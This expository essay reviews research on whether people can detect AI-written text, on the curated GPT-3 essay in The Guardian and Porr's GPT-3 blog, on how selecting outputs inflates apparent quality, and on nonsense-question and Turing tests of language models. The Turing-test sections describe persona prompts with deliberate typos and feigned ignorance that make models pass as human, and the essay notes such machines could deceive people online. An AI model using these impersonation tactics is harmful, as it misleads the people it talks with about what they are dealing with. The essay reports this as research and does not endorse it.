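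Readers' answers agreed a little more than expected by chance, with a score of 0.07 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha. This is hardly more than Clark and colleagues had found, but with so many judgments, Jakesch and colleagues could be confident that the agreement was real. They exploited this small shared bias by training programs to predict which descriptions people would take for human, then using them to select machine-written ones. In new experiments, people called 65.7% of the selected descriptions human, compared with 51.7% of those that people had written. Because the language model itself had not improved, Jakesch and colleagues argue that a fooled reader is evidence of human vulnerability rather than machine intelligence.

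As a remedy, they proposed giving machines a recognisable way of writing. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Jeffrey Hancock compared this to a regional accent, which listeners notice without effort.

### Finding where the machine takes over

People who use language models usually write the beginning of a text themselves, but tests that ask readers to judge whole texts don't reflect this. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) had students of artificial intelligence at the University of Pennsylvania play a game with mixed texts. Each ten-sentence passage began with human writing, and about nine in ten switched to text from a language model. Players saw one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the machine-written text had begun. They earned five points for choosing the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they were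 late, and nothing if they stopped too early.

Over 21,646 rounds, players did modestly better than guessing. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, while guessing would have given 10% and 1.31 points. In some rounds the researchers replaced the continuation with part of an unrelated news article. They expected this to be trivial to spot, but players still averaged only 2.75 points.

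Players differed greatly in skill. One class got the same course credit however well it played, and did not improve with practice. Another, which received a detailed guide and earned more credit for higher scores, improved over time. Dugan and colleagues cannot say whether the guide or the incentive was responsible, because the same class got both. Players who said that a sentence defied common sense, contradicted an earlier one or was irrelevant did best, while those who blamed bad grammar did worst, which is consistent with the results for self-descriptions. Machine-written recipes were easier to spot than stories or news because players could check the steps against the ingredient list. For example, a step that adds cream is suspicious if the list has no cream.

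Most of the machine text came from GPT-2, which Clark's untrained workers could also detect. In a later round with GPT-3, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two models. They suspect the game is too coarse to tell strong models apart without far more data, so the result is not evidence for or against the drop to chance level in the earlier studies.

### Feedback and experience

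Clark's longest training used only three examples or pairs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native speakers of Czech 17 pairs of short passages. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the right answer after each pair. They improved as they went along and were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw no answers until the end.

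Feedback also corrected overconfidence. Without it, people who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. The group without feedback also tended to assume that human writing is easier to read, as they were far more likely to be right when they found the human passage more readable. This link was much weaker in the group with feedback. These results may differ from the 51.2% that Jakesch and colleagues found after feedback because comparing two passages directly makes differences easier to see.

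Long experience with language models can improve detection much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles under 1,000 words and write a paragraph explaining each decision. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Their accuracy was about 52%, the same as that of OpenAI's participants with GPT-3 five years earlier. Five who often used such models for writing or editing identified 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones, with no training or feedback from the researchers.

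These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, half of them written by GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. Some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or came from models instructed to sound human. The five readers' majority vote was wrong about one article. They recognised words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers had suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and wrongly believed that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

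The results cannot show how well frequent users do in general, because there were only five participants and the researchers recruited four of them for resembling an earlier top scorer. The five participants' accuracy also depended on the model. One took informality as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those meant to sound human. Another, who looked for words ChatGPT often uses, wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles as AI-generated in the round with Claude. The vote succeeded because the five did not all make the same mistakes.

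Such experts hardly existed in 2020, when few people had read much machine text. It is also uncertain how well they would have done with GPT-3. Companies train chatbots further to give helpful answers, which has given the chatbots something like the accent that Hancock proposed. GPT-3 had no such accent and continued whatever style the prompt began. The later experts show that people can learn to detect machine writing, but not that GPT-3's articles contained clues as obvious as a chatbot's.

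### Newer models and newer detectors

Most readers have not learned this skill. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news fragments and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human text and text from six models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves perhaps 50 judgments of human text. The study is therefore better evidence that people rated the six models alike than that they could not tell any of them from a journalist.

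Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to spot machine-written text either. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judged whether a person or a machine had written abstracts of studies in their own field, and were right 49.3% of the time. Ear, nose and throat specialists were right 44.7% of the time in a similar test, although reviewers in an earlier study of biomedical abstracts had reached 68%.

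The best new evidence that readers miss detectable differences comes from tests of language models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, without tools or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, about as often as an untrained person. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. It recognised all of the fully human documents and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones, but only 81% of those in which a model had written or reworded a person's ideas. On a larger set of texts, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled the work of one human author in 9,687 as machine-written.

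Many of the documents were already public, so they might have been in the detectors' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training ended, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. When asked for reasons, the detectors cited features that earlier studies of machine writing had also found. Text that most people cannot distinguish from human writing can therefore still contain plenty of evidence of its origin.

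## A newspaper essay and a blog post by GPT-3, 2020

Two of the most talked-about pieces of GPT-3 prose from 2020 were an essay in the British newspaper The Guardian and a post on a student's blog. For both, people picked the best of GPT-3's output, whereas in OpenAI's test with news articles a program chose among the drafts by length, not quality. The essay and the post therefore show what GPT-3 and a human editor could do together, and it is hard to tell how much of their quality came from the editor.

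### How The Guardian made its essay

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of its US edition, commissioned it after reading an AI-written bedtime story. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, ran GPT-3 for her, according to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*.

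Porr and the newspaper's staff wrote a prompt with two parts. The first was an introduction in the voice of an artificial intelligence, which mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and promised that it would not. The second asked for about 500 words, in simple, concise language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. Early press reports quoted only this much. The full prompt, which Hinton and Wagemans reprint in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, also supplied arguments that AI makes life easier and safer, and that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people.

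Porr generated eight essays because the quality of GPT-3's output varied. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking into a piece of about 1,100 words. If the eight essays kept to the requested length, she used roughly a quarter of the text. In a note below the essay, the editors disclosed the splicing and said they had also cut some lines and paragraphs and moved others.

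Porr later told Laura Smith of California magazine that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". The printed essay also included human-written sentences from the introduction, such as the one about Hawking, which Smith quotes as the words of the essay's "robotic author".

### The critics and the editor's reply

Readers shared the essay more than 46,000 times in three days. Critics mostly objected to the word "entire" in the headline and to the newspaper's failure to publish the drafts. The Next Web complained in *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) that the newspaper had published neither the full outputs nor its edits, so nobody could judge whether GPT-3 or the editors were mainly responsible for the essay. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that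 the spammers had composed *Hamlet*.

Fontanella-Khan replied that the newspaper had followed its normal process, in which a writer sends a piece and the editors bring out its most interesting arguments. "It's what we do with human writers," she said. Running a single essay would have lost the variety of tone and argument that had struck her, and all eight would have been too much to print. She considered the result representative of GPT-3's best outputs, a more modest claim than the one in the headline.

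TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* (2020) objects to the comparison with human writers because editors do not ask a writer for eight versions of an article and then choose the best parts. If they dislike an article, they reject it.

The editors' note also said that the newspaper could have run one of the essays whole. The Guardian printed one a few days later, and Hinton and Wagemans, who study argumentation, thought it clearly could not have passed for a normal opinion piece. Other outputs had ignored the word limit or included random lists from the internet. Although the editors had chosen the best parts for the spliced essay, Hinton and Wagemans found an argument in only nine of its 17 paragraphs. The arguments they analysed followed familiar human patterns but had obvious weaknesses.

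### Porr's blog

The Guardian essay was labeled as GPT-3's work, so it did not test whether readers would mistake GPT-3's writing for a person's. Porr had tested that in July with a blog under the pen name Adolos. He had no access to GPT-3, so he wrote a script for a doctoral student to run. For each post, Porr supplied a headline, an introduction and a photo. GPT-3 generated several versions of the rest, and he pasted in the best one with little or no editing.

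One post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr reported 26,000 visits to the blog and 60 subscribers, and said that only one person had written to ask whether GPT-3 was the author. A few commenters on Hacker News also guessed that GPT-3 had written the post, and other users voted down one of their comments.

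TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) looked at what the forum's users had discussed. The post had 198 points and 71 comments in 22 threads, but commenters approved of the article's arguments in only one thread. Most commenters described their own trouble with productivity, and some debated the title, which Porr had written. Visitors had clicked on the title before seeing any of GPT-3's text.

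The figures therefore show that the post attracted many visitors, but not how many of them believed that a person wrote it. Everyone in a detection test has to answer, whereas a visitor who suspected a machine, or thought the post was bad, could leave without commenting. Few people in July 2020 knew that a machine could write such a post, so most had no reason to wonder whether one had.

Porr thought GPT-3 was good at emotional language and bad at logic, so he chose to have it write about self-help, where readers expect little evidence. A reader copied one passage from the post into the forum thread *AI generated productivity blog reaches top of hacker news*. In it, a question about how to get into the habit of creative thinking is followed by the answer, "Well, the best way is to just do it!" The reader called the passage gibberish, but not very different from the latest productivity videos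 on YouTube.

The forum's users then narrowed the selection further by voting up one post. The blog's archive, *Nothing but Words* (Porr, 2020), lists five other self-help posts from 26 July to 1 August. Few people shared the blog's other posts, and TechTalks found the ones it checked visibly worse. The press reported on the successful post.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's outputs is good enough to publish, and that someone generates $n$ of them independently. All $n$ are bad with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

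$$P(\text{at least one good}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 30% of essays are good enough, the chance that all eight fail is $0.7^8$, or about 6%. The editor therefore has about a 94% chance of finding at least one good essay, even though the model fails most of the time.

A reader who sees only the selected essay can learn little about the model. According to *Doctor GPT-3*, the data scientist Max Woolf estimated that GPT-3 gave him usable results about five times as often as GPT-2. If GPT-3's rate was 30%, GPT-2's would be 6%. A single random essay would often show the difference. But someone who generated 40 essays with GPT-2 would have a 92% chance of getting at least one good one, nearly the same as with eight from GPT-3.

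Splicing paragraphs from several essays helps far more than picking one whole essay. If an essay has five paragraphs, each with a 30% chance of being good, all five are good in only 0.24% of essays, and the chance of getting at least one such essay in eight tries is about 2%. An editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight needs only one good version of each, and the chance of that is $0.942^5$, or 74%.

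These figures are illustrative, since nobody published GPT-3's success rate for opinion pieces. They also assume that the essays fail independently, but a poor prompt can spoil all eight at once, which makes extra tries less useful. Paragraphs from different essays may also fit together badly, leaving the editor to order and connect them.

### What a reader would need to know

To judge the system rather than its editor, a reader needs the exact prompt, the number of tries, the way someone chose among them, and the edits. The two cases of 2020 disclosed only some of this:

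| Information | The Guardian's essay | Porr's blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions and introduction, but at first not the arguments supplied | Headline and introduction, with no mark where GPT-3 took over |
| Number of outputs | Eight | "Several" |
| Selection | Best parts of each | Best whole version |
| Edits | Described but not shown | "Very little" |
| Rejected outputs | One essay printed whole, days later | None |

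The number of tries should include any prompts that someone tested and abandoned, since rewording a prompt until it works is also a form of selection. TechTalks also asked for the randomness setting and response length used for Porr's blog, so that others could run the same prompts and see whether the results were as good.

Some users of GPT-3 did publish such details. The essay experiment *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* gives the model's name, a temperature of 0.77 and the other settings. It prints the human author's words in bold and GPT-3's in plain text. One setting, "Best of: 18", made the software generate 18 continuations and show the author only the one with the highest average probability per token.

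The blogger Lsusr used GPT-3 to simulate an interview and chose among its answers. Lsusr also published five unselected answers to each of two prompts.

One way to measure selection is in bits, where each halving of the possibilities counts as one bit. Picking one essay out of eight takes three bits, and picking each of five paragraphs from eight versions takes 15. This measures how much choosing a person did, but not how much the choosing improved the text. Measuring the improvement requires comparing selected outputs with random ones.

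### GPT-2's poems, picked and unpicked

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) made this comparison with poems by GPT-2. In its first study, 30 people each continued a poem from two given lines, and GPT-2, fine-tuned on the work of professional poets, continued the same lines. Judges then saw pairs of one human poem and one GPT-2 poem, and could earn €0.50 for correctly identifying which was which. They were right 50.21% of the time. The human writers were amateurs who had spent only about 11 minutes on the whole task. The researchers also chose which GPT-2 poems to use, so the study could not separate the model's skill from the researchers' judgment.

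The second study used published poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. A larger version of GPT-2 received the first two lines of each poem and generated several continuations. Köbis and Mossink agreed on the best continuation for one group of judges and drew one at random for the other. Each of the 185 judges saw ten pairs of poems, so guessing would give five correct answers on average. A separate group of 384 people said which poem in each pair they preferred.

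| GPT-2 poems | Correct answers out of 10 | Times people preferred the human poem, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best, chosen by the researchers | 5.37 | 6.23 |
| Taken at random | 6.55 | 6.69 |

Judges did clearly better than chance with the random poems, but not reliably better with the selected ones. Selection removed about three quarters of their advantage over chance. The model, the opening lines and the human poems used for comparison were the same in both conditions, which is strong evidence that selection made the difference. People who could name a poem's author did better, but the effect of selection remained after the researchers allowed for this.

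The result for the selected poems is less certain than the difference between the two groups. With 96 judges in that group, a true average from about 5.0 to 5.8 would fit the data, so people may have been slightly able to spot even these poems. The paper's subtitle nevertheless refers to "experimental evidence that people cannot differentiate" the two kinds of poetry, without mentioning that this result depends on selecting the poems. Even if GPT-2's best poems could pass as human, people still preferred the professional's poem in 62% of pairs.

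How much selection matters depends on the model and the task. Readers did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3's short news articles, even though nobody had picked the best ones. GPT-3 evidently produced passable news reports often enough that no editor had to select them, but The Guardian's experience suggests that it could not yet do the same with opinion pieces.

### Whether choosing is part of creating

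Human artists also throw away most of what they make. A photographer may keep one picture in a hundred and still get credit for it. By the same reasoning, GPT-3 should not lose credit for a good paragraph because it also wrote seven bad ones.

The comparison does not account for who chooses among the drafts. When a poet rejects nine drafts and keeps the tenth, the poem reflects the poet's taste as well as skill with words. GPT-3 wrote most of the words in the Guardian essay, but the selection reflected Fontanella-Khan's taste. Obvious had likewise chosen which of its GAN's portraits to keep. A poet can also learn from a bad draft, but GPT-3's parameters did not change between essays, so its eighth was no more likely to be good than its first.

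But editors can only choose from what a system produces, so selection cannot help if the system has no chance of producing good output. A program that typed random letters would need about 12 million attempts, on average, to produce one particular five-letter word. GPT-3 produced enough readable paragraphs for a newspaper essay in eight attempts, so the editors' choices cannot account for most of the order in its sentences. Robbins's joke about spam and *Hamlet* therefore understates the model's contribution.

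Smith wrote a short story with AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3. She often asked for a new line several times in a row, moved lines around and deleted whole sections. At one point the program had a lonely man say "Goodnight, my love" to the robot that managed his working day. Smith found the line touching and worth keeping, although she thought the program had intended nothing and had only picked up that people often add an endearment when they say goodnight.

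Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. When most outputs are bad, finding the valuable one is a large part of the work and can reasonably be counted as part of the creative act. This does not limit creativity to humans, because a program could in principle choose among its own drafts. GPT-3's "best of" setting already did so crudely, but it returned the most probable text and so favoured the predictable over the surprising.

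## Questioning GPT-3, and the controlled Turing tests that followed

Readers of GPT-3's essay in The Guardian could not question the model, but people with access to it could, and from July 2020 several of them published its answers. They knew they were questioning a machine and were looking for its limits. Between 2023 and 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran controlled Turing tests in which people questioned hidden witnesses, some human and some machine.

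### Sensible and senseless questions

GPT-3 only continues a text, so a questioner first has to make the text look like an interview. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) used OpenAI's standard prompt of five factual questions with correct answers and typed new questions underneath. GPT-3 handled ordinary questions well. When Lacker asked for two reasons why a dog might be in a bad mood, it answered that the dog might be hungry or hot. Lacker wrote that, ten years earlier, such a conversation would have seemed to come from a human.

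Lacker then tried questions too odd for any web page to have answered. GPT-3 answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes, but it gave Lacker's foot two eyes as well. Its answer to how one sporgles a morgle was "by using a sporgle", and when Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. When asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker found this last kind of error fascinating because the person named did hold power around that time. Lacker advised judges in a Turing test to ask nonsense questions and avoid obscure trivia, at which GPT-3 seemed better than people.

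Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tested GPT-3 by having it continue short stories. OpenAI had not granted them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it without smelling anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. In their view, it continued the juice story with a death because phrases about death often follow phrases like those in the story.

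The juice story is weaker evidence than it looks. When a writer mentions that a drink looks okay and that the drinker cannot smell it, something is usually wrong with the drink, so a person continuing the story might also have had the drinker die. The sawn door is harder to excuse, because removing its top half would not help anyone move a table.

Two years later, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, repeated Lacker's approach with a newer version of GPT-3. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter (2022) reports that the model gave October 2016 as the date the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He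 thought most users missed this because they asked easy questions with answers in publicly available text.

### Whether a better prompt changes the verdict

Lacker had warned that GPT-3's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and that the standard prompt contained no nonsense questions. After five serious questions with serious answers, the most likely continuation is another serious answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI therefore added an introduction that said the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and that gave two examples of nonsense questions.

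Arram Sabeti tested this idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, with more examples in the prompt and the temperature set to zero, so that GPT-3 always gave its most probable answer. It rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The only nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people might also miss. Nobody could expect it to answer most of the sensible questions it rejected, such as one asking for a stranger's email password.

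GPT-3 also picked up some false cues from the prompt. It rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and accepted it after Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions. Sabeti also rewrote the eight nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled an example about rocks learning to play. The total of 29 out of 36 excludes these rewrites. Even when GPT-3 recognised that a question made sense, it did not always answer sensibly, and it said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox.

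Sabeti concluded that, in general, a success proves GPT-3 can do something but a failure does not prove that it cannot, since a slightly different prompt may work. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had published many experiments with GPT-3, argued this forcefully and blamed many reported failures on the people who wrote the prompts.

Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt asked whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. One correct choice between two options is also poor evidence of knowledge, because a random guess would be right half the time.

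The two sides were largely defending different claims. Sabeti and Branwen were concerned with what GPT-3 can do with a suitable prompt, while Marcus and Davis asked whether a user can rely on it. Someone who wants advice on mixing drinks needs reliability. GPT-3's best performance matters more for judging whether it understands, provided that the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

### How much a warning helps

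That proviso became the main issue in 2022. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022), a blogger using the name rictic gave GPT-3 a similar instruction and tossed a coin before each question to choose between one of Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions and a real one. On the first and only attempt, the model reliably told them apart. The blogger also noted that one of Hofstadter's questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, was not quite nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee nearly crossed on foot through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

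A reader replied that the warning makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that predicts text should start out almost certain that a question makes sense. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a question is nonsense change like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{nonsense} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{sense} \mid \text{question})} = \frac{P(\text{nonsense})}{P(\text{sense})} \times \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{sense})}$$

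The last fraction measures how strongly the wording points to nonsense. The reader guessed that the probability of nonsense is about 1 in 10,000 without a warning and 1 in 3 with one. To raise that probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the last fraction must be about 40,000 without the warning but only 8 with it. A crude cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might be enough for 8. Reaching 40,000 would probably take some knowledge of what the words mean. Similarly, a trick question in an exam mostly catches students who do not know the subject.

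Davis (2022), who co-wrote the juice story, suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer and published every question he asked. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis judged that it did better than chance on his small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

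By then GPT-3 was no longer a single model, which makes these later tests hard to compare with Lacker's. OpenAI had fine-tuned newer versions on examples labelled by about 40 contractors. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), Gary Smith inferred that the contractors were correcting the model's answers by hand. The OpenAI description he quoted supports a less dramatic reading, in which the contractors labelled training data and training on it changed the model's answers in general. Either way, a correct answer in 2022 does not show that the 2020 model could have given it.

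### Nonsense questions and later models

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt, according to a comment on rictic's post. Hofstadter soon changed his mind about such systems. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) quotes an interview in which he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had also come to think the human mind is less mysterious and complex than he once imagined.

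Better-disguised nonsense still fools many models. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, the share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest-scoring OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each rejected 48%. The comparison does not include the newest models of late 2026. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, graded the answers and agreed on about 80% of them.

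Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help, and in several model families it worsened the results. Arena suggests that training on solvable problems teaches a model to produce an answer instead of challenging the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, also reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

Size does not fully explain the weakness Lacker found either. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on the user's own device made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, while three comparable small models did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often. The first model refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions that it should have answered. The large differences between models of similar size suggest that the weakness depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not inherent in language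 models.

### One hidden witness, 2023 and 2024

Lacker and Hofstadter showed that GPT-3 gave absurd answers, but not whether an ordinary person would have recognised it as a machine. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen set up a public website where an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a single witness for up to five minutes, then judged whether the witness was human. The 1,979 participants came mainly through social media. Jones and Bergen excluded some games, such as those by interrogators who had met only machines in their last three games, and analysed the remaining 4,730.

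The machine witnesses were 45 combinations of a model, a prompt and a temperature, along with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA follows simple rules and has no knowledge of the world. In Lacker's article, a version of it answered a question about who was president in 1801 with "What answer would please you the most?" Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to find out how easily interrogators would mistake any machine for a human.

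Interrogators took ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for a human in 22% of games, and GPT-3.5, a later member of GPT-3's family, in 20% with its best prompt. The two-point gap is well within chance for samples of 171 and 79 games, so it does not show that ELIZA was better at the game. GPT-4 passed as human in 6% to 49.7% of games, depending on the prompt, and real people did so in 66%.

The website's software chose successful prompts more often, so the best one appeared in 855 games and some of the others in fewer than 30. Reporting the best of many attempts usually makes a system look better than it is, as choosing from eight drafts did for GPT-3 in The Guardian. To rule this out, Jones and Bergen needed to test the best prompt again on new people.

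They did so in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), with a slightly adapted prompt and hypotheses they had registered in advance. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly divided them into five groups. One group served as human witnesses, and the other four questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or one of those humans. Everyone played one game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and the human witnesses in 67%.

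GPT-4's result in the first study was therefore not just luck. The second study's title still overstates the result, because there was a statistically reliable 13-point gap between interrogators' responses to GPT-4 and to people. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators answering at these rates would have been right 56.5% of the time, by the same calculation as for GPT-3's stories. For ELIZA the figure is 72.5%. Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, so even ELIZA came close to meeting his forecast.

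Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4's score of 54% with the 50% expected if interrogators guess. But people who know that some witnesses are machines also doubt real humans, who scored about 67%, so a machine indistinguishable from a human would have scored about the same. Jones and Bergen attribute the low human score to people's growing belief in what AI can do.

GPT-3.5's improvement is the strangest result. In 2023, with the original version of the winning prompt, it had passed in only 14% of 28 games. The second study used a newer version of the model and paid participants instead of volunteers who had sought out the game. Pass rates evidently depend a great deal on such circumstances, so a claim that GPT-3.5 passes or fails means little without them.

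### A human and a machine side by side, 2025

Turing's three-party game avoids general suspicion because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in earlier three-party tests with older language models picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. For their 2025 test, they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator, with both conversations on a split screen. The 1,023 games they analysed had a median length of eight messages.

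This table brings together the main results of Jones and Bergen's three studies. It gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took each witness for a human:

| Witness | 2023, one witness | 2024, one witness | 2025, against a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 67% | Depends on opponent |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | – | – | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | – | – | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | – | – | 38% |
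| GPT-4.5 without persona | – | – | 36% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 54% | – |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 50% | – |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | – | – | 21% |

In the last column, a score of 50% means that interrogators chose the machine as often as the person. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored 69% with the students and 76% with the Prolific participants. LLaMa-3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 45% with the students and 65% on Prolific. The difference between 45% and 50% could be due to chance, but the Prolific score is reliably above 50%.

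ELIZA's 23% rules out the simplest explanation for GPT-4.5's success, that interrogators were careless or would believe anything. GPT-4o's 21% is less informative about the model because Jones and Bergen never gave it the persona. None of the three studies included the original GPT-3.

### What the persona did

The prompt without a persona told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also contained the rules and recent news. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

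The winning prompt of 2023 told the model to write mostly in lower case, make spelling mistakes and never use a full sentence when a word or two would do. It also gave the model a character who was bad at maths, knew no foreign languages and was "not even really going to try" to convince anyone. Short replies give an interrogator little to examine, and the ignorance hides how much more a language model knows than a person. Turing had expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose for the same reason.

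The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. The people who wrote it had an advantage over people writing ordinary prompts because they had studied transcripts of earlier games and the reasons interrogators gave. Before the 2025 test, they also tried five prompts with seven models and kept the best combinations. They then tested those combinations on new people, so the selection does not inflate the final scores. But the prompt's writers deserve some of the credit for the win, much as The Guardian's editor was responsible for choosing the paragraphs in its essay.

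### Which questions worked

Most interrogators did not follow Lacker's advice. In 2025 they preferred small talk to the bizarre remarks that worked best, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Lacker had found GPT-3's weakness to such remarks by asking it how many eyes a foot has.

Other questions became less useful as models changed. In 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right in 75% of games, and those who asked about logic or maths in 78%. By 2025, human experiences and the weather were among the least useful topics. Verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, and one interrogator explained that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

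These figures do not prove that asking a particular question improves judgment. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many had probably already made up their minds. Someone who thinks of a strange question may also be a better judge in other ways. Assigning questions to interrogators in an experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

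Experience with AI gave mixed results. In 2023, people who knew more about language models or had more practice at the game tended to judge more accurately. In 2024, people who said they knew more about language models did no better, and in 2025 neither that knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots helped. By contrast, Russell and colleagues found that five frequent users were far better than others at judging finished articles. Chatbots have recognisable habits that show in an essay, but few of them appear when a chatbot plays a persona that writes three words in lower case.

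### Passing without understanding

A pass shows that a machine can stand in for a person in a conversation of that length without the other person noticing. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability and think it is important in its own right, because such a machine could take over some jobs or deceive people online. The dispute over whether a pass also shows intelligence or understanding is much older.

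In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against the Turing test by describing an imaginary machine. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line. It would pass the test, yet all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent, because how the behaviour is produced also matters.

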